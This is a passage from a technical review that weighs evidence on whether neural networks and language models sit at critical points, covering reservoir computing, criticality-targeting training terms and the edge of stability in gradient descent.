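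Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, found a different pattern in an artificial grammar. Its sentences grow as symbols split in two, and a symbol can also change to match its neighbours. A temperature parameter controls how strictly symbols match. Correlations followed a power law at every temperature below about 0.24 and fell quickly above it. The transition was sharper in longer sentences, up to 4,096 symbols. Physicists call this a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, in which the system is critical across a whole phase instead of at a single point.

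The result is surprising because chains in equilibrium whose units affect only near neighbours should have no transition, as Ising found for the one-dimensional magnet. Toji and colleagues suggest that symbols far apart in a finished sentence were neighbours when the sentence was short, and still carry the effect of having been neighbours. *Berezinskii--Kosterlitz--Thouless transition in a context-sensitive random language model* (2024) studied an earlier version with long-range interactions. In its simulations at one setting, the transition looked like an ordinary continuous one, so the type of transition may depend on details of the grammar.

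| Study | Source of the text | What the temperature controls | Where power laws appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakaishi and colleagues | Trained language models | Choice of the next token | Near 1 |
| Kühn and Rosenow | Grammar with a fixed tree | Choice of the next token | At every temperature tested |
| Toji and colleagues | Grammar with context rules | How symbols adapt to neighbours | Everywhere below about 0.24 |

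The first two studies reach conflicting conclusions about what a power law in text means. The third is harder to compare with them because its temperature is a parameter of the grammar's rules, so lowering it is not the same as sampling from a trained model at a lower temperature.

Farid explains repetition at low temperatures by how a model escapes from a loop. In GPT-2 and Pythia, coherent text appeared only in a narrow band of temperatures between repetition and nonsense, and some prompts had no such band. The chance of leaving a loop at each token followed the Arrhenius law from chemistry, which gives the rate at which molecules cross an energy barrier. Here the barrier is the gap between the score of the token that continues the loop and that of its best competitor. This gap grew as the loop went on, then levelled off.

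If the chance of escaping a loop at each token is about e to the power −(gap/temperature), escape within N tokens becomes likely once the temperature exceeds the gap divided by the natural logarithm of N. For a gap of 5, that temperature is about 1.1 for 100 tokens and 0.54 for 10,000. The lower edge of the coherent band therefore depends on the length of the text, whereas a true critical temperature should settle at one value as texts get longer. This makes the edge poor evidence for a critical point. There could still be a transition near 1, because a model can leave one loop and fall into another, and the fraction of time it spends in loops could change sharply.

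### Chaos when a model reads its own output

Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input, so small differences could grow from token to token and from layer to layer. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and tracked the model's internal states as it generated its reasoning. The states from runs with slightly different inputs separated in sudden jumps, then stayed a limited distance apart. The attention and fully connected layers amplified differences, while normalization and residual connections damped them.

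Jaca and colleagues interpret this as chaos. But a model that always picks the most probable token writes the same text until a change is large enough to alter one token, and then it continues from a different text. The output can therefore jump without the difference growing steadily and exponentially. Even if the model were chaotic, it would be on one side of the boundary between order and chaos, not at it.

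In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) removed the jumps by feeding back the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing a token. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the next input is a mixture of the two. With a fixed prompt and only the latest mixture as input, the model becomes a smooth deterministic system. Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

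The loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, with a positive Lyapunov exponent. In one detailed scan of the smallest model, 30% of the settings were chaotic, with bands of repeating text among them. As the settings changed, some cycles of text kept doubling in length, and the intervals between doublings shrank by a ratio within 0.008% of Feigenbaum's constant, which many simple equations share as they approach chaos. Jones also used the model's derivatives to predict how long the system would linger near a cycle that had just vanished. Jones fixed the predictions before running the test trajectories, and 42 of 48 were within one step.

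This is much better evidence than a fitted power law, because Jones names the control parameters, predicts behaviour near a boundary and checks the prediction. But the boundaries are specific to this loop, and there are many of them rather than a single edge between order and chaos. Jones stresses that ordinary generation, which samples tokens and keeps a growing context, is a different system. The transitions are also of a kind found in equations with very few variables, so they do not involve the correlations across many units that define a critical point in a magnet.

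## Do networks perform better at the critical point?

To test claim 3, that networks perform best near the boundary, researchers have to move a network towards or away from the boundary and measure how well it does. "Better" can mean three things, and a network can improve in one sense while getting worse in another. Greater computing capacity means that the network retains more information about its inputs or can compute more complicated functions of them. Faster training means that gradient descent reaches a low training error in fewer steps. Better generalization means a lower error on new data. *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021) makes nearly the same distinction, between expressivity, trainability and generalization.

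### Random recurrent networks

The oldest evidence concerns the computing capacity of recurrent networks. In reservoir computing, an input signal drives units whose connections are fixed, usually at random. Training adjusts only a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the units' states. It therefore doesn't alter the network's dynamics, and experimenters can vary them independently. Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004), in *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, concluded that such networks can perform complex computations on a stream of inputs only near the critical boundary.

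*At the Edge of Chaos*, a companion paper by Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein, calculates where that boundary lies for units that output either 0 or 1. Each unit receives connections from K others, so on average it also sends connections to K others. Suppose two copies of the network differ in one unit. If each of the K units it feeds changes its output with probability 1/K, one difference produces one further difference on average, and the network is critical. This average is the branching parameter applied to differences instead of activity. The probability depends on the input and on the mean and variance of the weights, so the researchers could calculate a critical line before training any readout.

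The networks were tested on two kinds of task. In the first, the readout had to report whether three successive input bits contained an odd number of 1s, several steps after the bits had arrived. In the second, it had to compute randomly chosen functions of the last five bits. A weighted sum of the raw bits cannot solve the first task or most versions of the second, so the network has to remember the bits and combine them nonlinearly. Performance was highest close to the calculated line between the ordered and chaotic phases. In the ordered phase, the networks lost the earlier bits too soon. In the chaotic phase, their state also depended on their initial state, which made the input hard to read out.

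Natschläger and colleagues also had each unit scale its incoming weights according to an estimate of how easily its output would flip. Some networks started deep in the chaotic phase, with a weight variance of 100, and others deep in the ordered phase, with a variance of 0.01. Both groups moved to the boundary between the phases, and their performance rose to that of networks whose variance the researchers had set to the critical value.

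This is good evidence, because the researchers named the control parameters, predicted the boundary and moved networks to it. They also tested many functions, whereas the cellular-automaton experiments evolved rules for a single task. But every task required a memory of several steps, which networks near the boundary are good at.

### When a long memory hurts

A long memory does not help with some tasks. In *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, Carroll (2020) simulated reservoirs of 100 units with cubic activation functions. Random searches found some reservoirs that performed best at the edge of chaos and others that did not. In the main task, the reservoir received the x variable of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions, and the readout had to reproduce the z variable.

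One reservoir performed worse near the boundary because its state no longer followed the Lorenz system closely. A fixed readout works only if the same state of the input system always produces nearly the same reservoir state. As the reservoir approached the boundary, its own dynamics contributed more to its state, and this relation weakened.

Another reservoir failed because it became too slow for its input, a fast-changing signal from a different chaotic system. Suppose a single linear unit keeps a fraction a of its previous state at each step and adds the new input. A constant input of 1 builds up to 1/(1 − a), but an input that alternates between +1 and −1 produces swings of only 1/(1 + a). The unit responds 3 times as strongly to the constant input when a = 0.5, and about 200 times as strongly when a = 0.99. A reservoir near the boundary likewise smooths out fast changes, which were needed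 for this task. When Carroll drove the same reservoir with the Lorenz signal, it did best at the boundary, so the best setting depended on the task.

In all of these simulations, the reservoir's capacity, measured by the entropy (variety) of its states, was highest at the boundary, even when the errors were growing. Carroll deliberately looked for counterexamples, so the results do not show how common they are. A tutorial review, *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), cites the results as evidence that the rule is not universal.

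Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues (2019), in *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, systematically varied the difficulty of the task. They used a neuromorphic chip, whose analogue circuits imitate 32 spiking neurons. Each neuron had 32 incoming synapses. The control parameter was the share of these synapses that carried outside input, while the rest carried spikes from neurons on the chip. A local learning rule kept firing rates steady. With little outside input, the rule strengthened the connections between neurons until the branching parameter came close to 1 and avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.5. In software simulations of networks of several sizes, the largest avalanches grew with the network, as expected at a critical point.

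The readout had to add up the last n input bits or report whether their sum was odd. Adding 5 bits worked best away from criticality, and adding 25 bits worked best near it. Cramer and colleagues also moved the same network between the two states by changing the share of input synapses from 0.3 to 0.8 and back. It did the odd-or-even task better far from criticality for 5 bits, and better near criticality for 15 bits.

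Near criticality, a single neuron's activity carried information about the input for about 60 milliseconds, compared with 20 milliseconds far from it. But the total information summed over all delays stayed about the same, so neurons with a longer memory carried less information about the most recent input. Older bits are useless for a 5-bit problem and can interfere with the newer ones. The information that neurons stored and passed to one another rose steadily as the network approached criticality, although performance on easy tasks fell. The control parameter changes both how strongly the input drives the network and how close the network is to criticality, so the two effects are hard to separate.

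Stoop and Gomez (2022), in *The Analysis of Mammalian Hearing Systems*, give a general reason why capacity and performance can diverge. They define computation as the destruction of information. An OR gate outputs 1 for three different pairs of inputs, so that output does not reveal which pair it received. By this definition, a digit classifier computes mainly by discarding information. An MNIST image takes 6,272 bits to store, while a choice among ten digits takes about 3.3. A state that preserves as much information as possible is good for representing a signal, but something else must determine which information to discard.

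### Trained recurrent networks

Reservoirs never change their internal connections, so they cannot show whether learning makes use of criticality. Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured avalanches in LSTMs they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They trained networks with between 8 and 128 hidden units, using 28 random starting points for each size. They counted a unit as active when its value was unusually far from its average, and defined an avalanche as a run of words during which at least one unit was active.

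In the smallest networks, the branching parameter rose during training and reached about 0.9 near the epoch with the lowest test loss. Near that epoch, avalanche sizes followed a power law up to a cutoff, although the exponent depended on the threshold for counting a unit as active. The larger networks stayed clearly subcritical.

Yet most networks reached a test accuracy of about 87%, whatever their size. If good performance required a branching parameter near 1, the larger networks should have done worse. Even 0.9 is not very close to criticality, since activity at that value fades over about ten words and the reviews were 500 tokens long. A plausible explanation is that a network with only eight units has to keep each one active for longer to carry the same information, while a larger network can spread the information over many units.

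Ren and Feng also explain why LSTM activity has a 1/f pattern when the networks are subcritical. In their model, each review has its own branching parameter, and the resulting mixture of fast and slow decays produces correlations over long times. This is close to the explanation of 1/f noise as a mix of memory times, and it needs no critical point.

### Regularizing a network to the edge

A feedforward network has no dynamics in time, so Feng, Zhang and Lai (2019), in *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, turned each network into a loop. They gave it a late layer with as many outputs as the input image has values, then fed that layer's output back in as a new input hundreds of times. If two nearby images ended up in the same state, the network was in the ordered phase, and if they stayed apart, it was chaotic. The theoretical boundary is where the average squared stretching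 factor equals 1. This average is similar to χ₁, but for a whole block of trained layers.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on Fashion-MNIST, passed from order to chaos during training. Its test loss was lowest at epoch 7, when the stretching factor was about 1. The same happened at epoch 5 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In both, the gap between training and test accuracy widened in the chaotic phase. ResNets approached the edge of chaos from the chaotic side as they became more accurate. A 40-layer DenseNet, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly, stayed chaotic until the researchers added dropout and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It then moved to the edge, and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed.

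Repeating the coincidence in several architectures makes it more convincing, but in the simple networks the stretching factor crosses 1 only once and the test loss has only one minimum, so the two can occur close together without one causing the other. Rescaling ReLU layers can also move a network across the boundary without changing its predictions. For example, doubling the last hidden layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights doubles the stretching factor at every input.

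In *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) used this idea to set the strength of weight decay. Their network had one hidden layer of 784 tanh units, as many as there are pixels in a Fashion-MNIST image. When this layer is applied repeatedly, the edge of chaos is at J² = 1, where J² is 784 times the variance of the weights.

When J² started at 0.25, ordinary training raised it by a constant amount per epoch until the network reached the edge. This increase was proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size. With a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 32 images and no momentum (which adds a share of earlier updates to each step), the constants in the paper imply an increase of about 0.004 per epoch, so reaching the edge would take about 200 epochs.

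Weight decay pulls in the other direction, and J² settles where the two effects balance. The learning rate, batch size and momentum all cancel, which gives

weight decay at the edge = D / (4 × number of training images),

where D is a constant that Zhang and colleagues measured from the growth of J² without weight decay. The formula gives 0.00005. In the experiment, a weight decay of 0.00009 held the network at J² = 1, and test accuracy was also highest at that value. Weaker decay left the network in the chaotic phase, where it overfitted, and stronger decay left it in the ordered phase, where it underfitted.

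This comes closer to the standard of the magnet than most work on trained networks. The formula predicts, to within a factor of about two, the weight decay that holds the network at the edge. But the claim that accuracy peaks there rests on a single small network and dataset. Accuracy always peaks somewhere between too little and too much weight decay, and with only one hidden layer there is no depth over which signals could fade or explode. J² also depends on the scale of the inputs. Halving the pixel values and doubling the weights would leave the hidden layer's outputs unchanged but make J² four times as large. A convincing test would repeat the experiment with different input scales and training-set sizes and check whether the peak stays at J² = 1.

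### Easy to train or able to generalize

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that one setting is best in every sense. In *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019) analysed networks so wide that gradient descent has an exact solution. The solution depends on the neural tangent kernel, a table showing how much a training step on one input changes the output for another, for every pair of inputs.

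Suppose there are two training examples, the table's diagonal entries are both 1, and the entry linking the examples is c. Gradient descent then learns the average of the two labels at a rate proportional to 1 + c, and their difference at a rate proportional to 1 − c. If c = 0.99, the difference takes about 200 times as long to learn as the average. If c = 0.01, the average and the difference take almost the same time, but a step on one example hardly affects the other. The ratio of the fastest rate to the slowest is the condition number, and a large condition number makes training slow.

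Deep networks treat all inputs alike in the ordered phase, as in the first case, and treat even similar inputs as unrelated in the chaotic phase, as in the second. Chaotic networks can learn each training label separately, but what they learn has almost no effect on new inputs. Xiao and colleagues compare these networks to hash functions, which turn similar inputs into unrelated codes. The table gives their results for fully connected networks with tanh or a similar activation function.

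| Phase | Condition number as depth grows | Influence of the training labels on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered, χ₁ < 1 | Grows almost exponentially | Persists |
| Critical, χ₁ = 1 | Settles at about half the number of training examples | Shrinks as 1/depth |
| Chaotic, χ₁ > 1 | Falls to 1, the best possible value | Shrinks exponentially |

The learning rate explains why this is consistent with the finding that very deep chaotic networks do not train. In the chaotic phase, the largest safe learning rate falls exponentially with depth. With χ₁ = 1.1, 50 layers reduce it roughly a hundredfold. Training therefore fails at an ordinary learning rate, but a small enough one would let the network memorize its training set.

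In this theory, the edge of chaos is a compromise between the chaotic side, where training is easiest, and the ordered side, where generalization is best preserved. At the edge, trainability and generalization deteriorate slowly or not at all with depth. The best setting should depend on the depth and the training time available, and with enough time it would probably be on the ordered side. The theory also supports Feng and colleagues' observation that chaos occurs together with overfitting.

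Xiao and colleagues confirmed their predictions on CIFAR-10 but left open whether the results hold for shallower and narrower networks. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) notes that tangent-kernel theory struggles to describe training at finite width. Real networks change their internal representations as they learn, so a network that starts on the chaotic side need not keep mapping similar inputs to unrelated outputs.

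### A loss term that targets criticality

The most direct test of claim 3 is in the paper that surveyed 80 image classifiers. Vock and Meisel added a term to the training loss,

α(λₜ − λ₀)²,

where λ₀ is the network's Lyapunov exponent, λₜ is a target value and α sets the strength of the term. With a target of zero, the term pulls the network towards criticality as they define it. They tested it in three settings.

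The first was MNIST, with hidden layers of 1,000 and 500 tanh units and four common initializations. λ₀ stayed positive with the ordinary loss but near zero with the extra term, and test accuracy was higher with the extra term for all four initializations. Vock and Meisel then tried targets of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 for λ₀, with the extra term at seven strengths. Accuracy was highest with λ₀ near zero and the extra term at a moderate strength.

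The second was loss of plasticity, in which a network trained on one task after another gradually gets worse at learning new ones. Vock and Meisel used 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two ImageNet categories apart, with 250 epochs per task. Under ordinary training, accuracy fell and λ₀ rose well above zero. Continual backpropagation, an existing remedy that resets a small fraction of little-used units, kept accuracy up and λ₀ lower. The criticality term improved accuracy by the same amount. When Vock and Meisel plotted accuracy against λ₀, the results from both methods fell on a single curve.

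The third was model collapse, the decline in quality when models learn from data that earlier models generated. They trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it, on MNIST, then trained each new generation on images from the previous one. After 40 generations of ordinary training, the images were nearly identical, and a classifier trained on them scored 10%, which is chance. With the criticality term, the classifier scored 94.7%.

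These are interventions, and the last effect is large. What remains to be settled is whether criticality is the reason.

### Would a penalty on sensitivity do the same?

With a target of zero, the term is smallest when the network neither stretches nor shrinks changes along its most sensitive direction. Ordinary training left λ₀ positive on MNIST and on the ImageNet tasks, so the term made the networks less sensitive to their inputs. As with the 80 classifiers, lower sensitivity could improve generalization without any phase transition.

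The criticality hypothesis also predicts that the best exponent is zero. The MNIST results fit this, but any penalty has a best strength, and here too zero depends on the units of the input. The MNIST network has three layers of weights and takes pixel values from −1 to 1. If the values ran from −2 to 2 and the first layer's weights were halved to keep the outputs the same, λ₀ would fall by (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23, which is more than the gap between the targets that Vock and Meisel compared. A classifier that scored best at zero would then have an exponent of about −0.23. Repeating the scan with rescaled inputs would show whether zero is special. Training another set of networks with an ordinary sensitivity penalty, tuned just as carefully, would show whether the target matters.

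In model collapse, the network instead becomes too insensitive. A decoder that produces the same image whatever its input has a stretching factor of zero, which the criticality term penalizes extremely heavily. A penalty that only reduces sensitivity would probably speed up the collapse. The best argument for Vock and Meisel's approach is that one term with one target prevented failures in opposite directions.

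But any lower limit on sensitivity, not just one at zero, might have prevented the collapse. The network without the extra term began slightly supercritical, approached λ₀ = 0 around generations 15 to 25 as its images got worse, and then dropped abruptly below zero as its output failed. Being near zero was therefore an early sign of failure in this network, even though it was part of the remedy in the network with the extra term.

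### A rule that holds networks critical

Vock and Meisel reported a contrary result in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (August 2026). They replaced the loss term with a local rule modelled on the way neurons regulate their own activity. The rule measures a unit's activity by how much its output varies across a batch of images. If the output varies less than the average input pixel, the rule strengthens a few of the unit's incoming weights by a fixed step, and if it varies more, the rule weakens them. The rule uses no information about the rest of the network or the task.

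Without gradient descent, the rule worked well. Networks with nine hidden layers of 1,600 units began with weights that differed by up to a factor of eight in scale, from strongly subcritical to strongly supercritical. After 20 epochs, all of them had λ₀ near zero and a branching parameter σ near 1. The σ result follows almost directly from the rule, which pushes every layer towards the same activity as the input.

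Vock and Meisel then combined the local rule with gradient descent on MNIST, using nine hidden layers of 1,000 units. Gradient descent alone drove λ₀ further and further above zero and gave the highest test accuracy. Larger steps of the local rule kept the networks closer to λ₀ = 0 but lowered their accuracy. The rule's weight updates partly opposed those of gradient descent, more so as the steps grew. Vock and Meisel conclude that the two processes have different objectives, and suggest adding a performance signal to the local rule.

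This explanation is reasonable, so the experiment does not show that criticality itself is harmful. The rule changes randomly chosen weights without regard to the task, which would damage learning even if λ₀ stayed the same. A control with random weight changes of the same size that do not move λ₀ towards zero could separate the two effects.

Still, the two papers together give reason to doubt that the first paper's accuracy gain came only from moving λ₀ towards zero. The loss term and the local rule both moved λ₀ towards zero, but the loss term raised MNIST accuracy and the local rule lowered it. The comparison is inexact because the networks differed in depth, but the first paper also found that accuracy depended on how strongly the term pulled on the weights. Both papers found that gradient descent makes these MNIST networks supercritical, which counts against claim 2. For claim 3, they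 support the narrower conclusion that a moderate penalty on very high or very low sensitivity can help when gradient descent balances it against the task, but they do not show that reaching the critical point improves performance by itself.

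## Is the edge of stability in training a critical point?

In Vock and Meisel's MNIST networks, gradient descent moved the Lyapunov exponent away from zero unless another rule pulled it back. But gradient descent does bring networks to a different boundary on its own, the edge of stability, which concerns the size of the training steps.

### One weight and one learning rate

Take a network with a single weight x and the loss ½ax², where a is the curvature of the loss. The gradient is ax, so one step with learning rate η changes x to x − ηax, or (1 − ηa)x. With η = 0.1 and a starting value of 1, three curvatures give very different results:

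| Step | a = 19 (factor −0.9) | a = 20 (factor −1) | a = 21 (factor −1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 3 | −0.73 | −1 | −1.33 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 1 | 117 |

Every step overshoots the minimum at zero. At a = 19, each step lands slightly closer to zero on the other side. At a = 20, the steps alternate between 1 and −1 forever, and at a = 21, each step lands 10% farther from zero than the last. The threshold between converging and diverging is a = 2/η.

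With many weights, the loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The sharpness is the largest of these curvatures (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). If the loss is quadratic, each principal direction follows the one-weight rule separately, so training diverges if the curvature in any one of them is above 2/η.

### Training climbs to the threshold

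Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness of networks during training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which calculates each gradient from all the training examples and so avoids the noise of random batches. One network had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 0.01, its threshold was 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as the quadratic rule predicts. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The sharpness then hovered at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling in the long run despite brief rises.

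The learning rate determines where the sharpness stops rising. When Cohen and colleagues trained a convolutional network with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228, so only a learning rate below 0.0009 would have kept it under the threshold throughout training. When they cut another network's learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, its sharpness immediately started rising again and levelled off at the new threshold of 300. They also derived a threshold of (2 + 2β)/η for gradient descent with the usual form of momentum, where η is the learning rate and β is the share of the previous update that each step keeps. The sharpness levelled off at that threshold too.

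### Why the oscillation stops growing

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training does not diverge. In a network, the curvature S along the sharpest direction depends on the other weights, whereas the quadratic approximation treats it as fixed. If the weights are a distance x from the valley floor, the loss includes the term ½Sx². The gradient of this term pushes the other weights towards lower S, with a strength proportional to x². This push is the same on both sides of the valley, so it adds up while the back-and-forth motion cancels out.

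Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Damian and colleagues reduce the process to two equations:

x in the next step = −(1 + ηy)x

y in the next step = y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β (unrelated to momentum) measures how strongly an oscillation lowers it. While x is small, y grows steadily. Once y is positive, x flips sign at each step and grows in magnitude. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a sharpness 1% above its threshold of 200, the magnitude of x doubles in about 35 steps. When x² passes 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. Once it drops below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and the cycle begins again. The equations are a form of the predator–prey model in ecology, with the oscillation as the predator and the sharpness as the prey.

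Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent behaves as if it were minimizing the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their analysis covers only the case of a single direction at the threshold. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with full batches. One direction reached the threshold at about step 2,900 and a second at about step 3,600.

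The interactions among several oscillating directions are hard to follow step by step, so the central-flow paper describes the average path instead. With one direction, the average of x² must equal 2α/β for the downward push on the sharpness to cancel the upward one. The resulting equation, the central flow, accurately predicted the long-term paths and loss curves of several architectures. The derivation was informal, but *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) recovers the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent when the valleys are very sharp.

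### Random batches and adaptive optimizers

With small random batches, the sharpness of the full loss usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches give lower levels. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that a different quantity, "batch sharpness", settled at 2/η for a range of batch sizes and learning rates on CIFAR-10. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches with more weight on larger gradients.

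They also warn that oscillation alone doesn't show that a network is at this edge, because random batches make the weights jitter even where the loss is nearly flat. To tell the two apart, they raise the learning rate or shrink the batch. Jitter only grows, but a network at the edge leaves its valley and the loss spikes.

Adaptive optimizers rescale the step for each weight, so the curvature that matters is the curvature after that rescaling. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models train at the edge of stability, using models with 43 to 787 million parameters trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. At each of more than 3,000 checkpoints, they froze the optimizer's rescaling, replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated training on it at several learning rates. They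 first had to cancel the directions of negative curvature, because a quadratic model diverges along them at any learning rate.

At many checkpoints, the simulation stayed bounded at learning rates up to the one in use and diverged at a slightly higher one. In one illustrative run, it was stable at the actual rate and unstable at 1.2 times that rate. This edge-of-stability state disappeared when batches were small, and it often disappeared, sometimes permanently, when the learning rate dropped late in training. Language models therefore commonly train near the edge of stability, but training does not require it.

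Researchers still haven't settled on a definition of the edge for such optimizers. *The Road Taken* (2026) lists about a dozen competing formulations and finds systematic offsets between families of optimizers, which largely vanish after two further calibrations. The threshold for plain gradient descent doesn't need these calibrations.

### From oscillation to chaos

In the one-weight example, the bounce at a = 20 is regular. Farid gives a simple case in which larger steps make it irregular. The loss is (x² − 1)²/4, which has a minimum at x = 1 with curvature 2. When the product of the learning rate and this curvature passes 2, the weight begins to alternate between two values. It cycles through four values when the product is above about 2.47 and through eight near 2.58. From about 2.62, Farid found no repeating cycle of up to 64 steps. This repeated doubling of the cycle length, called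 period doubling, is a common route to chaos. So even with one weight, chaos begins at a larger learning rate than the edge of stability.

*Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (Kalra, He and Barkeshli, 2023) reports the same route to chaos in a two-layer linear network trained on one example. In the simplest case, the goal is for the product of two weights to equal 2. The sharpness at any perfect solution is the sum of the squared weights, which is at least 4, so every perfect solution is unstable at learning rates above 0.5. Self-stabilization cannot prevent this because there are no flatter solutions to move to. As the learning rate rose further, the sharpness cycled through two values, then four, and eventually became chaotic. Training diverged at learning rates above about 0.8.

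Larger linear networks trained on 5,000 random examples also showed period doubling. When the same networks were trained on CIFAR-10, their sharpness instead fluctuated within dense bands, with correlations over long times. Kalra and colleagues traced these correlations to the images, whose variation across directions follows a power law.

Farid trained a one-block transformer with full batches at 56 learning rates η from 0.02 to 4. In every run that did not diverge, the sharpness ended at or above 2/η, usually about 7% above it. At small learning rates, the loss alternately rose and fell from step to step. At larger ones, the fluctuations became irregular, and near the upper limit some runs trained while others with slightly smaller learning rates diverged.

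Farid measured the curvatures in more detail in 26 of the runs. Each run had between two and six curvatures above 2/η, and the largest exceeded it by 5% to 14%. Yet the average curvature along the step that training took was within 0.2% of 2/η. This is because training in this state nearly returns to its starting point every two steps, as *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes. If one step takes the weights from A to B and the next takes them back, the gradients at A and B must be equal and opposite, because each step is −η times the gradient. The gradient therefore changes by twice its own size over a distance of η times its size. Curvature is the change in gradient per unit of distance, so its average along the step is 2/η. The curvature in the sharpest direction can be higher because a step usually mixes several directions.

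A small change to the weights of this transformer grew by at most 1.9% every two steps, and in some runs did not grow at all. At the fastest rate, it would take about 490 steps to grow a hundredfold. This is at most weak chaos, which helps reconcile two descriptions in the literature. Damian and colleagues call training at the edge of stability "far from being chaotic", which is true of their equations for one direction. The central-flow paper calls it "often chaotic" when several directions interact.

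In a three-layer ReLU network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) found that sharpness was near the threshold over one range of learning rates. Training was more chaotic in a separate range of larger learning rates, where tiny changes in the rate altered the final network unpredictably.

### How it compares with a critical point

The edge of stability meets most of the criteria illustrated by the magnet. The control parameter is the learning rate times the sharpness, and the order parameter is the size of the oscillation. For plain gradient descent, the theory predicts exactly where the boundary is, without fitted parameters. Lowering the learning rate also changes the sharpness as predicted.

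A magnet's critical point is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many spins, whereas 2/η is an exact boundary even for a single weight. Physicists call the second kind of change a bifurcation. The edge of stability does resemble a critical point in that a disturbance fades more slowly the closer the system is to the boundary, as activity does in a branching process near its critical value. But this slowing describes how one number changes over time. Nobody seems to have shown that correlations diverge across the weights or units of a network at the edge, as they do across the spins of a magnet.

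Network size also affects whether training reaches the boundary. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises less in wider networks, and in some very wide networks it never reaches 2/η. This isn't finite-size scaling, which would require the transition itself to become more abrupt as networks grow. One way to look for a collective transition would be to check whether the number of directions above the threshold grows in proportion to network size. Farid's two to six directions come from a single small architecture, which isn't enough to tell.

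The best argument that the edge of stability is a critical point is that training reaches it without outside tuning. In a sandpile, the standard example of self-organized criticality, slowly added grains steepen the pile until slides of all sizes carry the excess away. Similarly, sharpness builds up slowly during training and oscillations reduce it. But in Damian and colleagues' equations the oscillations have a typical size, set by √(2α/β), whereas a critical system has no typical size. The oscillations are less regular with several unstable directions or random batches, so a fair test would measure the distribution of their sizes in networks of several widths and check whether the largest grow with width.

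*Self-organized criticality in neural networks* (2021) argues more broadly that learning generally leads to a scale-free distribution over the trainable variables, and supports this with simulations of feedforward networks. However, scale-free distributions have many causes other than criticality, and the argument does not depend on the 2/η threshold.

Finding Feigenbaum's constant in the period doubling would not be evidence that the edge of stability is a critical point either. As in Jones's language-model loops, it would suggest simple dynamics in a few directions rather than collective behaviour.

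### Two edges with similar names

Bukva and colleagues remark in a footnote that the χ₁ = 1 boundary for signals "should" technically be called the edge of stability. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, do the reverse and use "edge of chaos" for the state of the weights during training. The two boundaries concern different things:

| | Edge of chaos in a deep network | Edge of stability |
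|---|---|---|
| What repeats | Layers, within one pass through the network | Training steps |
| What grows or shrinks | The difference between two inputs | A displacement of the weights |
| Where the boundary lies | χ₁ = 1 | Sharpness = 2/η |
| What brings a network there | The designer's choice of initial weights | Training itself |

Cutting the learning rate in the middle of training shows that the edge of stability is different from criticality in how signals pass through the network. The cut immediately puts the network well inside the stable region for gradient descent, but it changes no weights, so signals pass through the layers exactly as before.

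Kalra and colleagues' experiments also show that the two boundaries are distinct. With the standard scaling of weights, a ReLU network initialized at a weight variance of 2, the critical value for signals, never reached the edge of stability, even after its loss had fallen below 0.00001. A network initialized at 0.5, well inside the ordered phase, did reach it. Initialization therefore influences both boundaries, but starting at the critical value for signals can keep a network from reaching the edge of stability.

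### Does the edge help networks generalize?

Cohen and colleagues (2021) made no claim about generalization. The idea that the edge of stability improves generalization comes from an older observation that networks trained with small batches or large learning rates often have lower sharpness and lower test error. Andreyev and Beneventano's result explains the lower sharpness, since a limit on batch sharpness keeps the sharpness of the full loss even lower.

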